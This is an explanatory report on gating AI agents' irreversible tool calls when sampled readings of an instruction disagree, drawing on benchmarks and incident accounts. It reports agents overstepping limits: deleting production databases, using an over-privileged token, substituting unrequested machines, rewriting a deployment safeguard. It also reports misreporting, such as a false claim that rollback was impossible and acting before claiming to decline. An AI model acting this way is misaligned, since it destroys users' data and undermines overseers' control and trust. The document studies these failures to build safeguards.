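# Pausing AI agents before irreversible actions when their reading of the instruction is unstable

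## What does it mean to gate an action on a stable reading of the instruction?

A stability gate checks whether an AI agent interprets an instruction consistently before the agent takes an action its user cannot undo. The gate has the agent's underlying language model interpret the instruction several times and compares the results. It lets the action go ahead unless the interpretations disagree too much, in which case it holds the action until a question to the user or a further check settles what the user meant. The method assumes that a model that has misread an instruction will often read it differently on another try.

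### Agents, tool calls and sampling

An agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes the model as planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting until it finishes or needs a person's input. The model only produces text, so to change anything in the world it writes a tool call, which is a structured request with a tool's name and some arguments. For example, the tool might be `delete_database` and the argument the name of a database. Separate software, called the harness, reads the request, executes it and returns the result to the model. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this division in coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, where the model proposes a shell command or a file edit and the harness runs it. A gate sits between the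 proposal and the execution because the harness can still block or delay the call at that point.

The gate also depends on how language models generate text. A model assigns probabilities to the possible next fragments of a text, the software draws one of them, and the process repeats. The same input can therefore lead to different outputs on different runs. The gate uses this variation to measure how stable the model's reading of an instruction is. Repeated runs should produce the same action if the instruction leaves room for only one, but may produce different actions if it leaves room for several.

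An action counts as irreversible when the user cannot undo its effects with reasonable effort or expense. Sending an email is irreversible, and so is deleting the only copy of a file. Circumstances matter as much as the type of action, since the user can restore a deleted file if a nightly backup has already saved it.

### Three old databases

Suppose a user types "delete the old staging database" to a coding agent. (A staging database holds the data a team uses to test changes before releasing them.) The agent finds three candidates on the server: `staging_old` has "old" in its name, `staging_2023` has the earliest creation date, and `staging_v1` was replaced by the team last month. None of them has a backup, and the user meant only one.

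Ji and colleagues call an instruction underspecified when it leaves the correct operation, object or scope unstated. This one leaves the object unstated. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) distinguishes underspecification from ambiguity, which is a property of the words. Underspecification depends on how the request relates to its context, so the same request can be complete in one setting and incomplete in another. If the server held only one staging database besides the current one, this instruction would be complete.

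For the gate's purposes, a reading is an interpretation of the instruction specific enough to determine the next action. The gate therefore has to collect readings after the agent has looked at the server. Ten samples taken before the model has seen the list of databases will all agree that the user wants the old staging database deleted, but none will identify which database that is.

### The four parts of the gate

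The gate needs a way to recognise irreversible calls so that it can leave harmless ones alone. Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's provider label it as read-only or destructive. By default, a tool without labels counts as potentially destructive. But the labels are only hints, and a dishonest or careless provider can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. The "destructive" label also covers changes that remove or overwrite something rather than add something, whether or not a backup exists, so it doesn't show exactly which changes are irreversible. And because the label applies to the whole tool, a tool that runs arbitrary shell commands carries the same label when it lists databases as when it deletes them.

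*POLAR* (2026) argues that existing safety mechanisms rarely check whether an action is irreversible before it runs, and supplies a hand-written map of which tool actions can reverse which others. Someone has to write a new map for each new set of tools. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the whole gate. It sorts tool calls into four classes: read-only, reversible, compensable (the effect stays, but something can make up for it) and irreversible. The class determines which responses are available. In the paper's simulation, removing this matching and leaving extra verification as the only response raised the share of task runs with a harmful side effect from 7.02% to 15.53%, with the same amount of computing. The simulation assumes how well each response works, so the result supports sorting actions by reversibility in principle but doesn't show how much harm the sorting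 would prevent in practice.

In the example this part is easy. The proposed call deletes a database that has no backup, and the gate proceeds to the readings.

The simplest way to produce several readings of the instruction is resampling, which means running the model ten times on the same conversation and recording which database it takes the user to mean. A paraphrase probe rewords the instruction, perhaps to "remove the previous staging DB", and checks whether the model's choice changes. A perturbed-context probe changes a detail around the instruction that should not matter, such as the order in which the three databases are listed. Reordering would reveal whether the model picks whichever database comes first, which resampling alone could miss.

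Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, rejects repeated sampling for interactive agents because it multiplies computation and delay at every step of a long task. This objection is weaker against a gate that samples only before irreversible calls, though the user still waits while the samples run. Matsnev instead has the model produce, in a single pass, a score for how incomplete the request is, and asks the user once the score reaches a threshold. This takes much less computation, but it relies on the score reflecting the model's actual uncertainty, and Matsnev lists overconfidence as a known weakness of such scores.

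The gate needs a way to decide whether two readings are the same. In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out that two sentences are equivalent when they share a meaning, but the equivalence of two actions also depends on their consequences for the task. A command in the database's own language and a request to the cloud provider's interface can look completely different yet destroy the same data. Two calls to the same deletion tool can differ only in whether they save a final snapshot first, which determines whether anyone can restore the data later. A comparison that is too fine will report disagreement when only the wording differs, while one that is too coarse will treat all three databases as "delete a staging database" and miss the disagreement over which one to delete.

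**A threshold and a response.** Suppose the target is `staging_old` in six of the ten readings, `staging_v1` in three and `staging_2023` in one. If the gate lets a call through only when at least nine readings match, it holds this one. The agent can then ask the user which of the three to delete. It can also check other sources, such as the team's migration notes, which might show which database the team meant to retire. Or it can refuse and leave all three in place, which makes sense on an overnight run when nobody is there to answer.

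The most common reading across samples may not be the one the user intended. Zhang and colleagues describe ambiguity as missing intent that more sampling cannot recover, and their controller sends a call straight to clarification when its ambiguity score is too high, before it weighs any costs. A thousand samples would give a precise estimate of how often the model chooses `staging_old`, but no further information about what the user had in mind. Sampling can reveal that this information is missing, but the agent has to get it from another source.

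### Four kinds of doubt

An agent about to delete a database can be unsure about several things, but disagreement about the instruction bears directly only on its doubt about what the instruction means.

In the running example, the doubt is about *what the user meant*. An agent can also be unsure *what is true of the system*. The user may have named `staging_old` outright, while the agent does not know whether a live service still reads from it. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents recognise when to stop, has a small case of this kind, in which the user clearly refers to a 2 pm meeting but the calendar shows it at 3 pm. A third doubt is *whether the action is wise*, since the user may plainly want `staging_v1` gone without knowing that tomorrow's release test needs it. A fourth is *whether the action is authorised*, since the database may belong to another team.

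These doubts call for different responses. Lin and colleagues match an underspecified instruction with a clarifying question, missing knowledge with retrieval, and an unreliable tool or environment with verification. In its account of agents, Anthropic similarly distinguishes gaps that an agent can fill by research from questions of preference or intent that only the user can answer. Lin and colleagues add that a method that combines different sources of doubt into one score cannot, by itself, identify the right response.

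This is a hazard for the gate because samples can disagree for any of these reasons. If the harness samples the agent's *next action*, some runs will delete `staging_old` and others will first check for open connections. Those runs may share a reading of the instruction and differ only in caution. It seems better to sample the agent's answer to a narrower question, such as "Which database does the user want deleted?", and to check for doubts about the system separately. Matsnev's method similarly records the model's confidence in its action separately from its uncertainty about the request, since choosing among many similar products is a different problem from interpreting "find me a shirt" when the user gives no size or colour.

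Real cases tend to mix the categories. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from an internal log of agent misbehaviour in which a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. That could have been the wrong job, and it could also have been someone else's. The same account uses the label "overeager behaviour" for cases in which the agent understands the goal but goes beyond what the user would approve, for example by deleting something it judged to be in the way. A stability gate does little to prevent this, because the agent could read the instruction correctly in all ten samples and still overstep it in each one.

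She and colleagues contrast two errors. In the first, a user asks an agent to "request $30" from someone, and the agent proposes paying that person instead. The instruction was clear, but the agent chose the wrong tool. In the second, the user tells the agent to "handle" some requests, and the agent pays overdue tickets, although rejecting the requests or just reporting them would have fitted the instruction equally well. The gate is meant to catch the second kind of error. It might also catch the first if most samples avoid the mistake, but that would be a side benefit.

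### Why pause selectively at all?

A simpler rule would have the user confirm every tool call. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks before it runs commands or modifies files, and Anthropic reports that users approve 93% of these prompts. Anthropic calls the result approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a newer figure of 97%.

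High approval rates alone are weak evidence, since most of the commands are presumably fine. An experiment in the same article provides better evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in what they were told was a coding study, and partway through each session one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it was arguing for replacing these prompts with an automated check. The testers also had no projects of their own at stake, so people guarding their own data may well do better. Still, the decline over a session is what one would expect if repeated prompts reduce attention.

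The opposite rule is to confirm nothing. Ji and colleagues observe that practice is moving towards autonomy, which leaves the agent's own judgement as the only check between an instruction and an irreversible effect. Anthropic's log already includes a case in which an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted remote code branches.

A rule between these extremes asks the user to review only a few calls. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) recommends approval gates for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, designed so that automation bias (undue trust in a machine's output) and overload don't undermine meaningful review. Irreversibility alone may still select too many calls, because an agent that tidies servers deletes things all day, and most of those deletions are what the user wanted. With the stability gate added, a deletion triggers a pause only when the instruction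 seems to leave open what to delete or how much.

### What must hold for the gate to work

The gate can catch a misreading only if the samples disagree. If the user meant `staging_v1` but all ten samples choose `staging_old` because that name closely matches the instruction, the stability score is perfect and the gate allows the deletion. No threshold can catch this kind of self-consistent error, because it gets the same score as a correct, unanimous reading.

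Samples must also mostly agree when the agent has read the instruction correctly. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 irreversible calls, 50 of them based on a misreading, and samples disagree in 60% of the misread cases and 10% of the correct ones. The gate then pauses 30 calls that needed it and 95 that did not. That is far better than prompting the user for all 1,000 calls, but about three in four pauses are unnecessary, and users may still learn to approve them without checking.

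The agent also has to use the pause to get the missing information. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026), a study of steering agents by their uncertainty, stresses that predicting failure accurately does not by itself make an intervention effective. If the gate stops 30 of the original 50 wrong actions and users correct the misreading in 24 of those, the other 26 still go ahead, 20 because they never triggered a pause and 6 because users approved them.

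Published designs can be optimistic about how reliably human approval catches failures. The simulation by Zhang and colleagues assumes that it removes 96% of the failures that reach it, while Anthropic's testers, even early in a session, let through more than four in five dangerous commands. So keeping prompts rare may not be enough, and the wording of the question probably matters too. "Delete `staging_old`? Yes or no" repeats the agent's guess, which the user can easily approve without thinking. A list of the three databases, with the date each was last used, makes the user choose. Anthropic's usage data weakly support this, since users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval and only 3% of individual permission prompts. Plans differ from prompts in many ways, but the gap suggests that people who click through permission requests will engage with a question that gives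 them something to decide.

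## How often do agents do damage by acting on a misread instruction?

The case for a stability gate depends on how often agents do lasting damage because they misread what the user wanted. Published figures range from more than a quarter of runs, in a test that used deliberately vague instructions, to fewer than one in a thousand in simulated coding work at OpenAI. Part of that gap comes from newer models, and much of the rest from differences in what each study counts. None of these studies includes a stability gate, so any conclusion about how well one would prevent this damage is an inference.

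### Vague instructions in DevOps

Ji and colleagues built UnderSpecBench, a benchmark based on DevOps, the routine work of releasing software and keeping it running. Its 69 task families include deleting a temporary branch, restarting a deployment and silencing an alert. Each family draws on a documented incident, a known security flaw or a tool's documented behaviour. The destructive data tasks, for example, draw on GitLab's accidental deletion of its production database in 2017.

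For each family the researchers wrote one fully explicit instruction by hand and then produced 31 variants by swapping phrases. The variants differ along three axes:

- **Intent** has four levels, from a plain statement of the action to wording that leaves the agent to judge whether the user wants it done now.
- **Target** also has four levels. At one end the instruction gives the object's full, unique name, and at the other it uses a phrase like "the old one" that fits several candidates.
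- **Blast radius** has two levels. The instruction places the same operation either on a contained system or on a shared or production system, where a mistake spreads to other people and nobody can undo it.

That gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 wordings per family and 2,208 prompts in all. For example, "Delete the old staging database" would be near the vague end of the target axis if three databases on the server could match that description. The environment, tools and correct action stay the same within a family, so any consistent change in behaviour should come from the wording.

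The agents ran in isolated containers with confirmation prompts switched off. After each run, a script compared the system's state before and after, using one list of objects the agent should change and another of objects it should leave alone. A run counts as a safe success if the agent did what the user intended and nothing more. It counts as a wrong-target run if the agent changed some other object, and as an over-scope run if the agent did more than the task needed, even to the right object. A run can be both wrong-target and over-scope. Because the script scores changes to the system, an agent can't improve its score by describing its work well.

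The table shows results at the two ends of each axis, pooled over five combinations of model and harness. The last three columns cover only the runs in which the agent acted.

| Axis (clearest or safest → vaguest or riskiest) | Agent acted | Safe success | Wrong target | Over-scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 70.9% → 59.5% | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
| Intent | 72.3% → 58.5% | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
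| Blast radius | 65.5% → 64.0% | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

Vague targets caused by far the most harm. Some of that harm is unavoidable once an agent decides to act, since a blind choice among four equally plausible candidates would also be wrong 75% of the time. It is therefore more informative that agents acted in 59.5% of the runs where the instruction didn't identify the object. In the logs, the agents inferred a plausible object from the surroundings and acted on it without confirming that it was the one the user meant.

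Blast radius had almost no effect on whether the agents acted. No combination of model and harness changed its rate of acting by more than five percentage points, although this axis had only two levels, which makes it a weaker manipulation than the other two. This suggests that a stability gate should rely on the harness, not the model, to decide which calls are irreversible, because the models' caution barely varied with the stakes.

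A gate would probably not solve one problem in the over-scope column. Even when the instruction named its target exactly, 31.4% of the runs that acted went beyond what was asked. Some of those instructions were still vague about intent, so misreading may explain part of the figure. But the over-scope rate also varied widely with the kind of system. Across all runs, it was between 14.4% and 37.6% for work on systems such as branches, build files and dependencies, 59.8% for deployment and traffic control, and 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring. Routing rules and alert settings are shared, so a change meant for one service can alter the behaviour of others. An agent can read such a request correctly and still not realise what else its command will affect. Repeated readings of the request would then agree, so the gate would not pause the agent.

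The abstract's figure of 55.8% to 67.8% for runs that crossed at least one boundary counts only runs in which the agent acted. As a share of all runs, the range across the five combinations of model and harness is 27.0% to 46.3%. For example, DeepSeek-v4 in the open-source harness OpenCode acted in 83.0% of all its runs and overstepped in 46.3%, which is 55.8% of the runs in which it acted. This combination also had the highest rate of safe success, at 36.8%, so a benchmark that counted only completed tasks could have ranked it first even though it changed wrong targets more often than any other.

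The three tested models were small or are now dated. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small, and the pooled figures are weighted towards the third, DeepSeek-v4. The prompts are also probably vaguer than those in ordinary work, since three in four leave the target at least partly unspecified. Ji and colleagues present the rates as a stress test of unsupervised agents and warn against using them to forecast incidents.

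### Stopping in time

An agent that refused everything would get full marks on a test made up only of unclear instructions. *AgentAbstain* therefore pairs its tasks. Both tasks in a pair use the same simulated environment and differ in one detail of the instruction, the environment or the tools. The agent should do the job in one version, but the changed detail means it should refuse or ask in the other. It scores only if it gets both right.

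Each pair has a should-act task and a should-stop task, so an agent that always acts or always refuses gets one of them wrong and completes no pairs. An agent that ignores the content and acts with probability *p* gets both right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%, so a higher score requires telling the two tasks apart.

The benchmark has 263 pairs in 42 environments. Of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing 59.5% of pairs, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. The average was 45.7%. Gemini passed 90.5% of the should-act tasks and 65.4% of the should-stop tasks, while Opus passed 76.5% and 79.0%. Opus was the only model that did better on should-stop tasks than on should-act tasks.

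Only two of the benchmark's eight types of reason to stop, a missing parameter and an ambiguous action, correspond to an underspecified instruction. Others include broken tools and conflicting records. On ambiguous actions, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 33.3% of pairs right, and the best model got 53.3%. Each type has only 30 to 39 pairs, so the ranking of models within a type is noisy, but no model did well on ambiguous actions. About half of all pairs ask for a report and change nothing, so a mistake there produces a bad answer but no lasting damage. On the should-stop tasks, models declined in 63.0% of runs when the task would change something and in 62.0% when it would not. This fits the UnderSpecBench result on blast radius, which came from different models and tasks.

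The failure most relevant to the design of a gate is what the paper calls post-hoc abstention, in which the agent carries out the action and then tells the user that it has declined or needs clarification. This happened in 2.6% of all runs where the agent should have stopped, but on tasks that change something the rate was 10.1% for GPT-5.1 and 8.6% for GPT-5.2. In one task, the user wanted to cancel a flight and book another but gave contradictory instructions for the rebooking. Seven models cancelled the flight before they pointed out the contradiction.

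The gate has to act before the call runs, because a check on the agent's final message would find a proper objection in such a case only after the harm was done. In the flight example, the instruction to cancel is clear on its own, so ten answers to "Which flight should the agent cancel?" would probably all match. The problem is in the second half of the request, so to catch it, the harness would have to sample readings of the whole instruction before the first irreversible step, for instance by asking what the user wants to have booked at the end.

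Among tasks where the reason to stop emerged during the work, 74% of the failures came when the agent continued after a tool had already returned the relevant information, so timing was not the only difficulty. Sampling the agent's response several times at that point might have shown disagreement about whether to act on the information, but the benchmark did not test this.

### Newer models

The benchmarks above do not include the strongest models of late 2026, and developers' own tests suggest that those models do much less damage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in realistic workplace applications such as email, messaging and project management. The tasks are adversarial, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but each can be completed safely. OpenAI ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, which is written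 rules for when the model should pause for the user's approval.

Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, produced a bad outcome in 18.8% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 3.4%. The rate of destructive actions was 2.9% for Sol and 0.0% for Astra. Unauthorised transactions were more common, at 38.0% for Sol and 6.8% for Astra. With the policy, Sol's rate of destructive actions also fell to zero, and unauthorised transactions fell to 7.4% for Sol and 4.3% for Astra.

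These figures are the best available indication of what a gate would add to a current model, and they show fewer failures for it to prevent. None of the failures in this test involved destructive actions. Most were unauthorised payments and leaked data, and the results don't separate cases where the model misunderstood the request from cases where it understood and went too far. OpenAI also cautions that a test without observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

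OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a test of whether a coding agent can finish a task without overwriting changes that a user has made in the same workspace. Sol scored 0.83 out of 1, slightly below the 0.88 of its predecessor GPT-5.5, and the smallest model in the family scored 0.73. When the task also had to be done correctly, Sol and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.44. An agent could read the instruction correctly and still fail this test by being careless with the user's work.

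To estimate how often its models take unwanted actions in ordinary work, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, removed the last turn of each conversation and had the new model rewrite it, with another model simulating the tools. An automated monitor flagged behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval, in 34 of Astra's turns (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of cases, against 2.8% for Sol, which could make Astra look safer than it is, but the gap was about as large after OpenAI excluded those cases.

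OpenAI published four of Astra's flagged cases, and none looks like a misread instruction. In one, a user asked for test accounts in a staging workspace. The model couldn't get access through the normal route, so it created the accounts directly in the database through an administrator connection. In another, it rewrote a safeguard that blocked deployment from an unreviewed branch. The user's goal was clear both times, and the model exceeded its authority in reaching it.

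Anthropic's June 2026 system card reports that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes takes destructive or reckless actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Based on the model's internal activity, Anthropic says that the model recognises these actions as transgressive while carrying them out. If so, they are examples of the overeager behaviour that a gate does little to prevent.

The rate is also low in well-specified infrastructure work. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 combinations of agent and model full administrator rights and had each attempt 12 repair and deployment tasks three times. A language model auditing the commands flagged 27 of 16,511 as dangerous, or about 0.16%. Those 27 include attempts to probe the benchmark's scoring as well as destructive shortcuts.

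At rates this low, a gate could pause far more correct calls than misread ones. If one irreversible call in 1,000 rests on a misreading, and samples disagree on 60% of misread calls and 10% of correct ones, as assumed earlier, the gate would pause 6 misread calls and 999 correct ones out of 10,000. The true rate of misreadings among irreversible calls is unknown because none of these studies measures it separately, but a gate that looks worthwhile on UnderSpecBench could produce mostly false alarms for a careful model doing clearly described work.

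### What went wrong in the public incidents?

Ji and colleagues list cases in which agents from several vendors took irreversible actions on real systems, and name underspecified instructions as one of the core causes. The cases include the deletion of a database by an agent from the coding platform Replit in July 2025 and a similar loss in April 2026 at PocketOS, which supplies software to car-rental businesses. Accounts of these and other incidents often fit a different explanation, that the agent held a false belief about the system or did something it had no permission to do.

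The clearest case of damage from a false belief happened at DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes how a coding agent was migrating the site's infrastructure in February 2026 when it ran a command that destroys everything listed in a state file, which is a record of the resources that a tool manages. The file was out of date, and the command deleted the production database along with its automatic snapshots. The agent presumably believed the file listed only what the migration should remove. Nothing in this account suggests that the user's request was ambiguous, so a gate that pauses the agent when sampled readings of the instruction disagree would probably not have stopped the command unless some samples happened to question the file.

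The instruction in the Replit case was very clear. The founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's agent and had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes anything. The agent deleted the production database, then told the founder that a rollback was impossible, but the platform's rollback restored the data. Kaya and colleagues do not report what the agent thought the deletion would achieve. Repeated samples of the agent's reading of the freeze would very likely agree that it should leave the database alone, so a gate that checks only for disagreement would let the deletion through. A gate that also compared the proposed call with the agreed reading could have stopped it.

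That extra comparison would also have helped in a case from OpenAI's internal use. A user authorised an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three named virtual machines. According to OpenAI, the agent couldn't find those names where it looked, so it substituted three other machines without asking, killed their running processes and forcibly removed working files. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one of them might be lost. The user had clearly specified which machines to delete, so if the harness had sampled "Which machines does the user want deleted?", the answers would probably have matched one another but not the agent's tool call.

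The two explanations differ most on the PocketOS incident. Ji and colleagues describe an agent working on a task that the user meant to confine to the staging environment. They argue that because the instruction did not enforce that limit, the agent acted on production and deleted the company's database and backups. On this reading, the instruction's scope was underspecified. Kaya and colleagues add that the agent ran into a credential mismatch, found an access token with excessive permissions in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the production database. This looks more like the agent exceeded its authority, possibly combined with a false belief about what the volume contained. A user who assigns a staging task does not normally leave open whether the agent may delete production data.

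Both accounts can be true, because an instruction can omit a limit that any sensible reader would supply. Ji and colleagues use "underspecification" broadly enough to cover every unstated boundary, and almost any instruction leaves some boundary unstated. A gate can detect only those on which the model's samples differ. The samples would probably all have answered "staging" to "Which environment does the user want changed?", and the gate would not have detected a problem, but they might have split on "What may the agent delete to fix the credential problem?"

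Two later incidents were widely reported but provide less evidence about causes. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported that William Baude of the University of Chicago had lost a year of constitutional law notes and his current syllabus, which he later recovered through Dropbox. The instruction to renumber pages may have left doubt about the numbering, but not about whether to delete the files. The agent later attributed the loss to its "own carelessness". This apology is weak evidence of what went wrong, but it is more consistent with a botched operation than with a misread request, and a gate that checks how the agent reads the instruction would probably not have paused it.

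*Do not let programs run commands on your machine* (TechRadar, September 2026) reports the other case, a developer's claim that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The story relies on a Reddit post that the developer has since removed, so it is weak evidence of how the agent interpreted the request, whether the request was ambiguous, or whether a gate would have fired. If the figures are right, the agent deleted about 470 files a second, too fast for a person watching the screen to intervene.

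Some losses come from faulty commands, not misread instructions. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 wiped users' home directories in "a handful" of cases when it had full access to the machine and no sandbox. The model was trying to change a variable that pointed to a temporary directory and accidentally deleted the home directory. OpenAI called it an honest mistake. Sampling more interpretations of the user's request would not have exposed the faulty command.

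These incidents are a biased sample, because people publicise dramatic losses, and a misreading that deletes the wrong test branch rarely makes the news. The "cancel my job" case in Anthropic's internal log, where the agent picked the job with the most similar name, is closer to the kind of error a gate is meant to catch, and it is known because the company kept a record. The incidents therefore can't show that misreadings are rare, but they do suggest that the best-known disasters are poor evidence for this safeguard.

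Controlled trials can examine causes without that bias. Kaya and colleagues ran 9,468 trials in which six small open-weight models carried out tasks on nine kinds of database. The tasks contained unannounced hazards, such as a request to clear "junk" out of staging when production data was within reach. With default permissions and no special preparation for recovery, the models permanently destroyed protected data in 3.0% to 16.8% of trials, depending on the model.

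In 215 of the 392 trials with such a loss (55%), the only thing lost was a backup copy of the orders table. One task told the agent to tidy up production, listed the five tables the application uses and asked it to remove anything else, which included the backup. A user who wrote that might well have forgotten the backup and wanted to keep it, but the instruction taken literally covers it, so repeated samples could easily agree to delete it.

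On Valkey, a database that keeps its data in numbered compartments, 23 of the 57 trials with a loss had another cause. The agent meant to empty staging but issued a command that clears whichever compartment is open. Every connection starts in compartment 0, where the researchers had put the production data. The agent had the right environment in mind but was wrong about which compartment was open, so checking that would have helped more than asking the user what to delete.

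## How is agreement about what the user meant measured?

To apply a threshold, the harness needs a number for how much the readings differ. Calculating it requires choosing what to change between runs and defining when two results count as the same. Most of the methods come from research on question answering, where a mistake produces a wrong sentence rather than a deletion. Researchers have only recently applied them to tool calls.

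### Where the methods come from

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) built on chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The method samples several varied chains of reasoning and keeps the most common answer. It discards the other answers because its aim is accuracy, but a gate needs them because they show what else the agent might have done.

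*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) measures a model's uncertainty by the entropy of its answers. Entropy is zero when all the probability sits on one outcome and rises as the probability spreads over more of them. Entropy over raw text overstates uncertainty because a model can word one answer in many ways. Semantic entropy corrects for this by counting answers with the same meaning as one. In the paper's example, a model gives the capital of France as "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 when each string counts separately, and the semantic entropy is 0.33 because the two Paris answers count as one.

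This method groups two answers together if each implies the other in the context of the question. Kuhn and colleagues had a small language model, trained to recognise implication, apply this test. Its judgements matched their hand labels for 300 answers 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

The original calculation uses the probabilities that the model assigns to its own text, which some providers hide. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) added a version that needs only the share of samples in each group, and found that it performed about as well. They sampled ten answers per question, changing only the random seed between runs. They aimed to detect wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from run to run, and they state that the method does not address answers that are wrong every time.

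*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that detects ambiguity by adding clarifications to the question. For example, "Who is the president of this country?" has no single answer until someone names the country. The method generates several clarifications, such as a note that "this country" means the United States, and collects the model's answers under each. If the answers differ from one clarification to the next, the question was ambiguous. If they still vary under a single clarification, the model probably lacks the knowledge to answer.

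### What to change between runs

**Resampling** runs the model several times on the same input, so only the random draw changes. If ten runs produce two different database names, the model gives appreciable probability to both on this input, though the split doesn't show why. If all ten produce `staging_old`, the choice is stable, but only for this wording and this list of databases.

The result also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how often the software draws less probable text. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable fragment, so the runs will mostly match however uncertain the model is. Rounding differences in the hardware can still make two runs of an agent differ, as Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) note in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*. A harness that samples readings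 at the low temperature its agent uses for ordinary work could find near-perfect agreement on almost any instruction.

A **paraphrase probe** rewords the instruction, which can expose a choice that depends on a single word. Suppose the model picks `staging_old` because the instruction and the name both contain "old". The rewording suggested earlier, "remove the previous staging DB", removes that match, and the model might switch to `staging_v1`. But "previous" also suggests the database that the current one replaced, which is `staging_v1`. A model that switches may have relied on a superficial match the first time, or it may have read two different sentences correctly.

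Paraphrases with this problem are easy to produce and hard to screen out. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) told a language model to reword parts of tool-use tasks while preserving their exact meaning. A second model scored samples from 1 (intent broken) to 5 (identical). All 50 reworded user requests scored 5, including one that changed "What day is it today?" to "What is the date today?", which is a different question for someone who wants the day of the week. The judge passed it because both requests would need the same lookup. That standard is reasonable for a benchmark of tool selection, but a gate before a deletion needs a stricter one. Reworded parameter descriptions had the lowest average score, 4.72. In one, "standard deviation" became "variance measure", which is a different quantity.

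A paraphrase probe also needs a baseline. If three in ten runs on the original wording choose something other than `staging_old`, a single run on a new wording that does the same does not show that the wording mattered. The harness would have to run each wording several times and compare how often each one leads to `staging_old`, which multiplies the number of runs.

A **perturbed-context probe** requires a change that has no bearing on what the user meant, which is hard to find. Reordering the list of databases qualifies, but adding a fourth database does not, because the user might have meant that one. Changing the date on which someone last used `staging_v1` does not qualify either. If the model switches to a different database after a reordering, it had little basis for its choice. The instruction may have been vague, or the model may be biased towards the first item in a list even when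 the instruction is clear.

The benchmark by Zhou and colleagues gives some idea of how often clear instructions would trigger each probe. It contains 199 single-step requests with known correct calls, which 21 mostly small models attempted with and without 22 kinds of disturbance. Typos and rewordings in the request or tool descriptions lowered accuracy by less than five percentage points in every model. Adding similar or duplicate tools typically lowered it by 10 to 20 points, and misleading tool names and descriptions lowered it by about 40. The most common error with misleading names and descriptions was choosing a tool whose name suggested efficiency even though its description listed a higher cost.

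This suggests that paraphrase probes would raise few false alarms on clear requests, while altering tool names would raise many that are unrelated to the user's meaning. The inference is indirect because the benchmark measures accuracy, not changes of action. Accuracy can stay the same when answers change, as long as equal numbers become right and wrong.

### When are two tool calls the same?

Suppose an agent writes `delete_database(name="staging_old", force=true)` in one run and `delete_database(force=true, name='staging_old')` in another. The two calls do the same thing, but an exact text comparison counts them as different because the argument order and quotation marks differ. Software can remove such differences by parsing each call into a syntax tree, a structured record of the function and its arguments, and comparing the trees.

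Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, compared ways of grouping ten sampled calls from each of eight models. On eight of ten test sets, scores based on grouping by syntax tree predicted errors slightly better than scores based on exact matching. Grouping by textual entailment, the test from the question-answering work, did substantially worse than exact matching. The researchers attribute this to entailment being the wrong kind of equivalence for structured output.

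A syntax tree still records only what a call looks like, so it would separate two different-looking calls that destroy the same data. A capable language model might match them, and Abichandani and colleagues tested one as a judge of tool calls. They needed it for a measure of how far two runs of the same agent drift apart, which adds up the disagreement at each step. They sorted pairs of calls into three types by program and then had GPT-4.1 label each pair:

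| Pair of calls | Number of pairs | Judged equivalent | Judged contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tool, same arguments | 1,602 | 97.6% | 2.3% |
| Same tool, different arguments | 343 | 6.1% | 93.9% |
| Different tools | 695 | 0.0% | 100.0% |

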